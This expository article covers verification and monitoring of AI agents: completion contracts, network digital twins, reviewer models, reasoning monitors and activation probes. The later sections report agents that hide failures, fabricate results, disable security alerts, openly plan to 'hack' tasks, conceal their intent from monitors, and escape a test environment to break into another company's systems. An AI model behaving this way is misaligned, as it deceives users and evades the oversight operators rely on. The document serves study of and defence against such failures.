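All 56 ordinary placements eventually passed, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. Of those 29, 16 passed after the agent was restarted and 13 after a further check. Waiting alone would have completed at most 40 placements, because a transfer that nobody requested never arrives. When the transfer was delayed, every first attempt missed the deadline, but 53 runs passed after recovery and 3 ended as unverified. All 50 deletions in the test also passed. The record keeps each missed deadline even if a later attempt succeeds, so recovery doesn't hide how often the service was late.

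Later readings contradicted none of the 109 placements the gate accepted. The true error rate could still be as high as 3.4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The later readings also used the same predicate as the gate, so they could reveal a file that had disappeared but not one with the wrong contents.

The system was less reliable at deciding who was at fault. Its diagnosis matched the researchers' in 28 of 39 failures without the artificial delay. A wrong diagnosis can waste time by making the system restart an agent when waiting would have been enough, but it can't cause the system to release a false report, because the state still has to satisfy the predicate.

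The gate raised spending by 5% to 17% on the two models for which the researchers had direct bills. Eight ordinary placements with Claude Sonnet 5 cost $1.57 without the gate and $1.84 with it. Five of the eight met the deadline without it, and all eight reached the required state with it. The verifier needed about a third of one processor core to monitor 100 contracts at once. These figures exclude the cost of running the storage service.

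The main drawback may be delay, since a user could wait two minutes or longer for an answer the agent would have given immediately. The experiment also covers only one service, two simple tasks and one artificial fault, and the agents made honest mistakes. An agent that tried to deceive the verifier might fool it more often.

### What a state check misses

A verifier checks only the conditions in its predicate. The placement contract checks the byte count, so a file of the right length filled with zeros would pass. A hash of the contents would catch this, but the operator would have to compute the expected hash before the run, and the verifier would have to get the file's hash from site B to compare. Orzechowski and colleagues chose the byte count because reading it takes little work.

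Unlisted side effects are harder to catch. The checks in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) confirm that the requested record exists, so an agent that creates it twice still passes. To gauge how much this might matter, the paper audits every request that could have changed something in 5,825 runs. Agents that worked through a command line made 3.30 such requests per task, compared with 1.23 for agents with ready-made tools. The command-line agents sent two or more to the same address in 61.8% of their tasks. Most were retries, and the platform refused 31% of the attempts. The audit covers the agents' requests and the platform's replies, but not the platform's final state.

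*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a complete correct version for each of its 507 business tasks. This comparison detects duplicate records and changes to unrelated orders, without needing a separate rule for each kind of error. Thirty of the tasks also need a check of the agent's final message, because the database doesn't record what the agent told the customer. The method suits a test environment, where nobody else is changing the database. In a production database, customers place new orders during the run, so there is no single correct final version. As on the log server, the operator can instead check the changes made with the agent's credentials.

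An agent can also break procedural rules and still reach the correct final state. Advani cites research on another customer-service benchmark in which agents did this in 27% to 78% of successful runs, for instance by skipping a required policy check. To catch these violations, an operator needs the record of the run as well as the final state.

Some states are difficult or impossible to read. Even with access to every storage site, a verifier that reads site A and then site B can miss a copy that moves from B to A between the two readings, and so pass a deletion that didn't happen. Other results are in systems the operator can't access. After an agent sends a payment, the operator's bank can confirm that the money left the account, but only the supplier can see whether it arrived. Until the supplier confirms, the verdict on "the supplier has the money" should be "undetermined", and the agent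 should report only that it sent the payment.

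## Checking network changes against intent

Reading a system's state shows what is true at that moment. Computer network operators also need to know what would happen under conditions that haven't occurred yet, such as a cable failure. Software can often predict this because the devices that carry the traffic follow simple rules.

A network carries data in packets, each with a header that gives its source, its destination and a few other details. Devices called routers compare each header with a table of rules, then drop the packet or forward it through a port, sometimes after changing part of the header. Because a forwarding table is a finite list, a program can follow the rules from router to router and compute what will happen to every possible packet. No method can make such complete predictions for every possible computer program. Firewalls that remember earlier packets are harder to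 model than routers, because they may treat the same header differently at different times.

### Intended, rendered and realised state

*Intent-Based Networking* (RFC 9315; Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) defines intent as a set of goals that a network should meet and outcomes that it should deliver, stated without specifying how to achieve them. One of its examples is an operator's requirement that every private connection have a protected path at all times. An instruction to deny traffic to one address range unless it comes from another doesn't count as intent, because it is a firewall rule.

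Suppose a company offers guest Wi-Fi on the same network as its payroll server. The operator tells an agent to make sure that guests can never reach the server and that payroll staff always can. This requirement is the intended state. The agent then writes a configuration for each router, and these configurations are the rendered state. Clemm and colleagues use "rendered" for the translation of intent into rules for particular devices. The realised state is what the routers actually do with packets.

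The agent may write a filter that doesn't do what the operator wants, or a router may accept a good filter but fail to apply it. Analyzing the configurations can reveal a badly designed filter, but detecting that a router hasn't applied a good one requires evidence from the live network.

### A filter on one of two paths

The company has four routers. Router A connects the guests and the staff, and router D connects the payroll server. Traffic from A to D normally goes through router B, or through router C if a link on that path fails.

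The agent adds a filter to B that drops packets from guests to the payroll server. It then pings the server from a guest device, sending short test messages that the server would normally answer. No reply arrives, as the operator wanted. The dashboards stay green because every router is working and no link is overloaded. The agent reports that guests can't reach the payroll server.

The report is correct for now. But C has no filter, so guests will be able to reach the server as soon as the link between A and B fails. More pings wouldn't have revealed this, because they would all have gone through B.

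Pings test very little, even while all the links work. The filter might block pings but let web requests through, and a missing reply may only mean that the server ignores pings. In IPv4, the two addresses take up 32 bits each, the two port numbers 16 bits each and the protocol 8 bits. These 104 bits allow about 2 × 10³¹ different headers. Testing them all at a billion probes a second would take about 640 trillion years.

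Even if the operator tests only those headers that go from the 256 guest addresses to the single payroll server, 48 bits can still vary (8 for the guest's address, 32 for the ports and 8 for the protocol), which gives 281 trillion headers. At a million probes a second, the test would take about nine years, and the operator would have to repeat it for each combination of failed links.

### Following all packets at once

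Header space analysis, which Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown introduced in 2012, avoids this problem by working with sets of headers instead of individual packets. It treats a header as a string of bits and describes a set of headers with a pattern in which x stands for either bit value.

A three-bit header is enough to show the method. Let the first bit be 0 for a guest and 1 for a member of staff. Let the second be 1 if the packet is addressed to the payroll server and 0 otherwise, and let the third be 0 for a ping and 1 for a web request. The packets that must never arrive are then 01x. The analysis of the path through B goes as follows:

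1. Start with every packet a guest can send, 0xx.
2. Router A sends packets for the payroll server, x1x, to B. The overlap between 0xx and x1x is 01x, so this set arrives at B.
3. The filter on B drops 01x. Nothing is left, so no guest packet reaches the server along this path.

If the filter blocked only pings, it would drop 010 and leave 011, which is a guest's web request. Any header left in the set identifies a specific packet that breaks the operator's intent.

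The result also depends on the starting set. A guest device can put a false source address in its packets, so unless A rejects such packets, the analysis should start from xxx. In that case, 11x would remain after the filter, so a guest posing as staff could send packets to the server.

In general, each router i has a function Tᵢ that takes the set of headers arriving at one port and returns the set leaving through another. If H is the set of headers that guests can send, the set that reaches the server is

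R = ⋃ Tₙ(… T₂(T₁(H)) …)

where the union covers every path from the guests to the server, and 1 to n are the routers on a path. The intent holds if R contains no header from a guest to the server. A pattern with 104 positions can describe more packets than anyone could ever send, so the computation is usually manageable. It becomes slower when many overlapping rules split the set into many small pieces.

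### From configurations to forwarding tables

Header space analysis needs forwarding tables, but an agent's proposed change exists only as configuration text. Batfish, an open-source tool from 2015, computes the tables from the text:

1. It translates the configurations of devices from different manufacturers into one common model.
2. It simulates the messages by which routers tell each other about routes, until the routes settle.
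3. It computes the forwarding table that each router would have.
4. It answers queries about those tables, such as which guest packets can reach the payroll server, and gives an example packet with its path.

Because Batfish computes the tables instead of reading them from live routers, an engineer can remove a link from the model and repeat the query:

| Failed link | Path from A to D | Guest packets that reach the server |
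|---|---|---|
| None | Through B | None |
| A–B or B–D | Through C | 01x |
| A–C or C–D | Through B | None |

The second row shows the fault before any cable breaks. A filter on D would fix it, since every path to the server ends there. The number of cases grows quickly with the size of the network. With 100 links, there are 100 ways for one link to fail and 4,950 ways for two to fail together, so an operator might check every single-link failure but only some of the pairs.

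VeriFlow, from 2013, checks changes as they happen. It works on networks where a central program, the controller, installs the forwarding rules on all devices. VeriFlow intercepts each new rule and finds the existing rules that overlap with it. It sorts the affected packets into classes, so that each device treats all the packets in a class the same way. It then traces the path of each class and checks whether it meets the operator's conditions. It doesn't need to recheck packets that the new rule doesn't affect.

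Suppose the company's network has a controller and the link between A and B fails. The controller tries to install a rule on A that sends all payroll traffic, x1x, to C. The rule affects two classes of packets, 01x from guests and 11x from staff, and VeriFlow finds that the guests' packets would reach the server. VeriFlow can block the rule, but then the payroll staff would lose access as well. Finding the fault with Batfish beforehand would have given the operator time to move the filter.

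### From snapshot to rollback

An organisation can build these checks into a fixed procedure for the agent's changes. The procedure relies on a network digital twin, a software model of the network, built from its configurations and state, on which people or agents can test changes. To move the filter from B to D, it might go like this:

1. Take a snapshot. The software collects the configuration and current state of all four routers and gives the result a version number.
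2. Check the proposed change. The software makes a copy of the snapshot with the new filter. It tests whether guests can reach the server with all links up and with each link down, and whether payroll staff still can. It also compares the copy with the original to make sure that no other traffic would take a different path.
3. Stage the change. The agent adds the filter to D, checks it, and only then removes the old one from B. In the opposite order, guests would have access to the server for a short time.
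4. Read the live state. The software reads the filter that D has installed and sends test packets from a guest device and a staff device.
5. Compare. The software takes a new snapshot and repeats the queries from step 2. The results should match the predictions.
6. Roll back if they don't match. The software restores the saved configuration and checks the network again. Many routers can also restore it themselves unless someone confirms the change within a few minutes, which helps if the change has cut off the operator's own connection to the router.

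In *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture*, a working document for internet engineers, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a similar role for twins. They note that operators already review a change's possible effects before making it, and afterwards test connections, monitor traffic and check table entries by hand. They call the twin a "risk-free environment", which is true of testing for the live network, but deploying the change still carries risk.

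In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on language models in network and cloud operations up to August 2026. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that look up information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run without supervision.

### Agents that plan the tests

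The operator needs expertise to choose the queries for step 2. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the equipment maker Cisco and the Swiss telecom company Swisscom that leaves this choice to agents. It has five, all running GPT-4o. One talks to the operator, and the others look up network data, assess the likely impact of a change, plan the tests and run them. Conventional tools such as Batfish compute the results. Aether doesn't write the change, and a person decides whether to deploy it.

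Aether stores its snapshots much as programmers store versions of their code. If the live network changes while Aether is testing a proposal, Aether compares hashes of each layer of data, such as routing or filters. If the live change and the proposal affect the same layer, someone has to update the proposal, and Aether repeats the tests for that layer and any that depend on it.

Auge and colleagues tested Aether on eight invented changes, each in a correct and a faulty version. They also used a laboratory network of 25 routers to recreate two past incidents from a major internet provider.

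| Test | Faulty versions blocked | Share of blocked versions that were faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Eight invented changes, average | 94% | 64% |
| One of the eight: a faulty backup path | 60% | 67% |
| Past incident: packets going in circles | 100% | 57% |
| Past incident: half of the traffic lost | 100% | 90% |

The 100% detection rate in the paper's abstract comes only from the two past incidents. The detection rate was lowest for the invented change most like the payroll case, in which router maintenance would expose a fault in the backup path. Batfish can compute what happens when a link fails, but only if an agent requests it, and a plan without that request would miss the fault. The agents sometimes left out important tests. In 25% of the runs for the incident in which packets went in circles, they didn't test connectivity from one end of the network to the other, although other tests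 caught the fault.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in real operations than in these tests, because most real changes are correct. The tests on invented changes used equal numbers of correct and faulty versions, and the averages imply that Aether blocked more than half of the correct ones. At the same rates, if 50 of 1,000 changes were faulty, Aether would block 47 faulty changes and more than 500 correct ones, and engineers would have to review them all. In the incident tests, most false alarms occurred because the agent that looks up network data wrote a bad query or misread the result. When the researchers counted only the test aimed at the main fault in each change, the share of blocks that were justified rose from 64% to 89%.

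The incident with the lost traffic also shows the weakness of test packets. The routers split traffic between two routes, one of which led nowhere, so a general test would have passed half the time. Aether's agents used the purpose of the change to check which routes each router should and shouldn't announce. Tests took just under four minutes on average for the invented changes and between six and seven for the incidents.

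### Conflicts with existing policies

A change can do exactly what one person asked for and still break a rule that someone else made. Suppose company policy keeps guests off the payroll server, and a manager asks an agent to give the tablets in a meeting room access to that server. The request doesn't mention guests, so the agent has to know that the tablets belong to the guest group to find the conflict.

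*NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) found that language models often miss conflicts between a request and existing policies because they lack facts about the network. Its system gives a model six tools for looking up these facts, such as a group's members, the shortest path between two points and a group's bandwidth limit. The model should approve a request only after it has looked up the relevant facts. To save time, a simple program first excludes existing policies that share no user group or device with the request, which removes about 90% of the comparisons.

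The researchers built a test set of 2,224 examples, 437 of which contained a violation. They compared NetInspector with a simple prompt:

| Model | Violations missed, simple prompt | Violations missed, NetInspector | False alarms, simple prompt | False alarms, NetInspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 172 | 19 | 57 | 29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 133 | 53 | 5 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 146 | 66 | 11 | 56 |
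| Qwen3-8B | 131 | 84 | 83 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72 | 116 | 573 | 83 |

Looking up facts helped four of the five models find more violations. The fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, missed more than before but raised far fewer false alarms. With NetInspector, the models missed between 4% and 27% of the violations, so the paper's headline miss rate of about 3% is lower than any result in its comparison of models. The paper also leaves unclear which methods NetInspector improves on, because the abstract gives a miss rate of 35–48% for language models, while the evaluation gives the same range for older methods that don't use them. All five models are small or inexpensive, and stronger ones might miss fewer violations.

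Unlike header space analysis, NetInspector doesn't follow all packets through the network. Its path tool returns the shortest path, so a model that relied on it could approve the filter on B without checking the path through C. NetInspector also compares policies two at a time, so it can miss bandwidth reservations that are harmless in pairs but together exceed a link's capacity. The examples are artificial, and Zhang and colleagues expect higher miss rates in production.

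### Networks with several owners

So far, one team could read every router's configuration. Larger organisations often divide this access among teams. One team's agent might have access only to router A, where the guests connect, and another's only to router D, in front of the payroll server. This limits the damage either agent can do, but neither can confirm from its own readings that the whole change worked.

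*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) presents a system called EvidenceNet for this situation. Like the storage experiment described earlier, EvidenceNet uses a completion contract, but its contract lists readings from several places. For each reading, the contract specifies the router, the exact command, the result that counts as success and how recent the reading must be.

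EvidenceNet judges whether a reading is current with a counter, which it increases after every successful configuration command. If it reads A when the counter is at 7 and an agent then adds a filter to D, the counter moves to 8, and EvidenceNet has to read A again. A conventional program checks that every reading came from the right router, resulted from the right command, is current and meets its condition. A language model then reviews the evidence and can reject a result that the program accepted, but it can't accept one that the program rejected.

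The researchers ran the system on small virtual networks. In 45 runs, the agents achieved the required result 32 times. EvidenceNet accepted exactly those 32. A method that used only the agents' commands and the immediate replies accepted none of them, because it had no evidence of the outcome. The test doesn't compare EvidenceNet with other ways of reading the network after a change.

In a second test, the researchers prepared 27 sets of evidence that looked satisfactory but weren't valid. Some readings came from the wrong router, some were substitutes for the real ones and some were out of date. A method that checked only the content of the readings accepted all 27 sets, including nine where the network had since developed a fault. EvidenceNet rejected all 27, even without the language model.

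The language model added nothing in a third test either. The researchers altered 24 sets of evidence in ways that the existing checks didn't cover, for example by presenting a summary from a monitoring tool as a router's own output. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 on every attempt. A short program rejected all 24, but the researchers had written its rules for exactly these defects, so it would probably miss others. Still, the test suggests that operators should write a rule for any defect they already know about instead of relying on a model to notice it.

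EvidenceNet can also give the agents one chance to repair a failed change. The repair worked in all nine attempts, but each time the agents sent commands to all three routers in the network when only one had a fault. Zhang and colleagues note that some of these commands may only have repeated existing settings, but unnecessary commands to other teams' routers can introduce new mistakes.

The system has no record of changes people make outside it, so its counter can show a reading as current when it isn't. It also reads the routers one after another, so the readings may never all have been true at the same moment. If the payroll contract covered only the normal path, EvidenceNet would accept the filter on B.

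### Should every action pass a test on a twin?

Nikhil Handigol, a co-founder of Forward Networks, which sells network digital twins, argues that agents shouldn't act without proof from a digital twin. In TechRadar's *‘Every other industry running mission critical infrastructure solved this problem years ago’*, he says agents will make changes at machine speed, so a mistake can spread widely, and proof therefore "becomes the precondition for letting an agent operate at all". SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as calling this certainty "the essential prerequisite for autonomous networking". The Digital Twin Consortium (2026), an industry group, similarly proposes that industrial agents should carry out only validated actions.

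The payroll example supports part of this argument, because analysis found a fault that neither pings nor dashboards could reveal before anyone got in through it. But Handigol has a commercial interest in the claim, and in the interview he doesn't compare networks with and without a twin. He also says that "a proof is only as good as its inputs", and several kinds of input can be wrong or missing.

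The snapshot may be out of date. Handigol suggests taking a new one immediately before each change, which reduces the delay but doesn't eliminate it. If it takes ten minutes to collect data from a thousand devices and a colleague reconfigures one of them in that time, the snapshot may describe a state the network was never in. Blocking other changes during the test would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop a cable from breaking. Checking every possible single-link failure in advance offers some protection, because the proof then still holds if one link fails before the change goes live.

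A twin also computes what a device should do, but a faulty device may do something else. If a bug in D's software makes it ignore the new filter, the twin will show that guests are blocked while the real router lets them through. Forward tests its model against hardware from every manufacturer it supports, but these tests can cover only the behaviour its engineers thought to try. Auge and colleagues rate the accuracy of models like Batfish as low to medium. Emulation, which can run the manufacturers' own router software on ordinary computers, reproduces more faults but needs far more computing power and still leaves out the hardware. Reading the live state after the change is therefore still necessary.

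A network path can exist and still be too congested to use. Suppose the main path carries 6 gigabits per second and the path through C has room for only 1. Batfish would correctly find that staff can reach the payroll server through C, but if the main path failed, most of their packets might get lost. Aether includes traffic simulators for such cases, though their results depend on forecasts of demand. According to Handigol, Forward's product currently proves the effects of changes on connectivity and security, and the company plans to add broader impact analysis.

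Part of the path may belong to someone else. If the company moves its payroll server to a cloud provider, the traffic will cross routers whose configurations the company can't read. The company's twin would have to include assumptions about those routers, and their owners can reconfigure them without notice. EvidenceNet's approach of collecting readings from each owner could help, but only if the owners cooperate and their routers' readings are accurate.

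Finally, the agent may have translated the operator's intent wrongly. Suppose it defines "guests" as the addresses used in the main building, but the visitor centre uses a different range. The twin could then prove that no packet from the main building's guests reaches the payroll server, even though visitors at the centre still have access. More accurate modelling of the routers wouldn't help. Handigol acknowledges that networks can be modelled with mathematical certainty "in a way human intent cannot".

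So it is reasonable to require a test on a twin for changes to routes and filters, where the models are strong and a test takes minutes, but the test isn't sufficient on its own. Requiring one for "every action" is too broad, because an agent that only looks up a route changes nothing that needs testing. For an upgrade of a router's software, a pass would be weak evidence that the upgrade will work if the twin doesn't model the new version, so the operator would have to rely more on upgrading one router at a time and checking each.

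Bilal and colleagues propose matching the required checks to an agent's authority. For example, an agent could read D's filter freely. Before changing it, the agent would need a successful test on the twin, a plan for staging the change and a saved configuration to restore.

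## Reviewing many runs with people and models

The checks described so far apply to one run or one change at a time. A company whose agents complete a million runs a month also has to decide which runs a person should look at. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours a month, or more than 500 full-time staff. Companies therefore use cheaper methods to select a few runs for people to investigate.

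### Samples, rules and anomaly scores

A random sample can contain failures that nobody predicted, because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what a bad run looks like. It also shows how common a problem is. If agents leave the task half done in 5% of runs, a sample of 200 runs will contain about ten such failures.

Sampling works badly for rare failures. Suppose only 100 of the million runs are bad. A sample of 10,000 would take five people a month to review and would contain one bad run on average. The chance that it contains none is about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

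A clean sample can also leave many bad runs undetected. If a share p of all runs is bad, the chance that n random runs are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean runs, an operator can be 95% confident only that there are fewer than about 300 bad runs per million. This assumes that the readers would have recognised a bad run.

Rules can check every run with almost no compute, but they find only what the people who wrote them thought of, such as a firewall change or a deletion of more than 100 GB. A rule for reviewing runs can be broader than one that blocks calls, because a false flag takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't stop the agent's work.

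Anomaly scores measure how far an agent's behaviour departs from its usual pattern. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, proposes calculating them from traces using entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is, for example, the share of calls that go to tool i. Suppose the log-server agent normally makes half its calls to list logs, a quarter to read the free space and a quarter to delete a log. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If the agent starts to divide its calls evenly among four tools, the entropy rises to 2 bits, and an engineer might want to know why.

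But if the agent makes half its calls to the tool that deletes logs and a quarter to each of the other two tools, the entropy is still 1.5 bits, because the formula doesn't depend on which tool has which share. The entropy also stays the same if the agent deletes last month's logs instead of expired ones.

Arigbabu presents entropy as a way to find where behaviour has changed, not to judge whether it was wrong. The evidence so far is limited to entropy scores for 72 artificial runs with known patterns and six runs, all successful, of an agent that writes study plans. The paper doesn't test whether unusual scores help find failed runs.

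### Models as reviewers

A language model can judge an action in context, which neither a rule nor a count of tool calls can do. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI travel agent that looks up a hotel's address. The lookup times out and returns nothing, but the agent gives the user a street address as if it had found one. The agent made no forbidden call, so a reviewer has to compare its message with the lookup result to find the fault.

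HINTBench tests how well models detect dangerous mistakes that agents make without any attacker. It contains 596 runs with an average of 24 steps. The researchers made most of them by taking safe runs and inserting one to three errors, such as a bank transfer without a required confirmation. Three people checked each candidate run, and the researchers kept only those that all three accepted.

On the synthetic runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at deciding whether a run was risky (the average of its F1 scores for risky and safe runs). When it also had to find the risky steps and assign each to one of five types of error, its score fell to 46. With twelve narrower types, its score fell to 36, even though naming a step within three steps of the right one counted as correct. Ready-made guard models, which developers train to detect unsafe content, did poorly with their standard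 instructions.

The results suggest that a model reviewer is more useful for choosing runs to investigate than for explaining what went wrong in them. But three quarters of the synthetic runs were risky, so the scores don't measure how many false alarms a model would raise in a fleet where almost every run is fine. Discarding the runs that people disagreed on probably also made the test easier.

A reviewer also needs to see enough of the run to recognise a failure that develops over many steps, like the ten individually harmless copies and deletions that filled the log server's disk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, staff observed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

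When a person is talking to the agent, their replies are also evidence. OpenAI describes using models to read users' reactions for subtle signs that something went wrong, including problems the users themselves haven't noticed. This can reveal kinds of failure that no rule describes. It can't help with an agent working alone at 01:10, because there are no replies to read. And like the transcript judge in the storage experiment, a model that reads only the conversation can't answer questions that the conversation doesn't contain enough evidence to answer.

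### When bad runs are rare

A monitor that is right about 99% of runs can still produce alerts that are nearly all false. Let π be the share of runs that are bad, s the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and f the share of good runs that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

If 100 of a million runs are bad, a monitor that catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones will raise 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its alerts will be real. Wrongly flagging only 0.01% of the good runs would cut the false alerts to about 100 and raise the share of real alerts to 47%. Improving the catch rate has much less effect, since catching all 100 bad runs while still flagging 1% of the good ones would raise the share only to 1.0%.

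Operators can also add a second monitor and investigate only the runs that both flag. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. In the table, each monitor on its own catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones:

| Monitors | True alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two, with unrelated errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
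| Two, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Two, with identical errors | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The third row assumes that the second monitor also confirms 90% of the first one's true alerts. Even then, most of the benefit is lost if the second monitor repeats only half of the first one's false alarms.

If the monitors' errors were unrelated, reviewing every run that either one flags would catch 99 of the 100 bad runs but raise almost 20,000 false alarms.

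Two copies of one model with the same instructions will probably make many of the same errors. Two different models may also share some errors, particularly if they read the same trace. A program that reads the server's disk uses different evidence, so it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the models.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from unusual or local setups. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model, reviewed everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and written reasoning. The system sent more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes. OpenAI's published examples included agents that worked around restrictions or tried to upload files to the public internet.

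In its first five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of runs, according to IT Brief Australia. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden goal. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests by staff. That averages about seven a day, few enough for people to examine each one.

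The low number could mean that serious misbehaviour was rare, that the monitor missed much of it, or both. OpenAI's main evidence on this point was that the monitor had flagged every interaction employees reported separately, and others they hadn't. But employees can report only what they notice. If they noticed 10 of 100 bad runs and the monitor flagged all 10, it might still have missed some of the other 90. To estimate how many, the company would need bad runs found or created without relying on employees or the monitor.

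OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that OpenAI researchers' work may not resemble that of other users. So a company whose agents issue refunds can't use OpenAI's coding traffic to estimate its own failure rate.

Comparing alert rates between two models is difficult even within one company. If a new model sets off twice as many alerts as the old one, it may behave worse, or staff may have given it harder tasks. OpenAI tries to tell which by having different models continue the same real conversations from the same point. For agents, another language model simulates the tools' replies, using the recorded calls and a saved copy of the code. But mistakes in these replies can reveal to the agent that it is being tested, which may change its behavior.

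Engineers can read individual cases to learn details that a count leaves out, such as which instruction an agent misread and which permission it shouldn't have had. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a user had told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

### The agent's written reasoning

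An action can look the same in the record whatever its purpose. If a coding agent edits a test, the change may correct a mistake in the test or make faulty code pass. The agent's written reasoning can help a reviewer tell the difference. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often openly stated plans to cheat, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second model reading the text could flag them.

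A model doesn't always write such plans down. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25*, a digest of research, reports findings that monitoring a model's reasoning remains effective when a task requires several steps of reasoning. A simple shortcut may need no written steps. The digest also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to acknowledge in their reasoning when they exploited a flaw in a task. The share of exploitation that went undetected fell from 88% without this training to 6% with it.

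Finding an explicit plan to cheat is therefore much stronger evidence that a run is bad than finding no plan is that the run is good. Suppose half of all bad runs contain such a plan and almost no good runs do. Finding no plan in the reasoning then only halves the odds that a run is bad.

Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. OpenAI found in 2025 that when researchers penalised models for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued but the models hid their intent. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* therefore uses reasoning as evidence only when developers have not trained the model to make its reasoning look good.

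OpenAI tries to avoid this effect in its current monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that when a run during training sets off a monitor, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the run in the training data. The model then gains nothing by hiding its reasoning from the monitor. But if the misbehaviour earned a high reward, training may continue to encourage it until someone fixes the task.

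Researchers have also tested whether models can control their reasoning on request. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers asked models, for example, to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in the reasoning. Across more than 13 models, success ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most models stayed below 10%. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of reasoning texts that were 10,000 characters long. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised success by up to four percentage points.

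Those results were reassuring for the models of early 2026, but they may not hold for later ones. By October, OpenAI was reporting that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, had gained more control over what their reasoning reveals, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). An operator who switches to a newer model may therefore find its reasoning less useful to a monitor than the old model's was. The test is also narrow, because a model that can't avoid a word on request may still leave out the real reason for an action.

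### Probes on a model's internal activations

Some monitors use the model's internal activity instead of its text. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that classifies those numbers. To build one, researchers collect activations from examples that people have labelled, say, "harmful" and "harmless", and find weights that separate the two groups. The simplest kind calculates a score

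z = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The probe raises a flag if z is above a threshold.

Suppose a probe uses only two activations, with weights (1.5, −1), b = −1 and a threshold of 0. Activations of (2, 1) give 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the probe flags the text. Activations of (1, 2) give 1.5 − 2 − 1 = −1.5, so it doesn't flag the text. Real probes use thousands of activations, but the calculation adds very little compute because the model has already produced them. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also raises more false alarms.

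*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that use probes as a first filter and send suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They use all of the model's layers, cover both the user's request and the reply, and did well when testers tried to get past them. Google DeepMind's probes screen for help with cyberattacks, using one middle layer and only the request. Known ways of evading a model's safeguards still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method in the study.

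Both systems look for people who misuse a model, so the results don't show how well a probe would detect an agent that deletes the wrong files or hides a failure. They also don't show whether further training could change a model's activations enough to evade a probe. A probe can learn the wrong distinction. If all its harmful examples mention attacks on computers and few harmless ones do, it may flag a security engineer's ordinary work.

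A company that rents a model over the internet usually receives only the model's text, so only the provider can run a probe. A probe's score also doesn't show which action was wrong, so a person or another model still has to read the run.

### Combining the methods

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) presents a layered system that uses most of these methods. The company published the description on 29 October, after agents had escaped from an isolated test environment in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As NDTV Profit and Diario TI describe it, the system works as follows:

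1. Probes screen an agent's activity, with settings that favour false alarms over missed cases. The system also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes didn't flag.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.
3. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the full history and run code in an isolated environment.
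4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before it decides whether to alert a person.

OpenAI sends internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, directly to the reviewer model, skipping the probes. It does the same with the training runs of its most advanced models. The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

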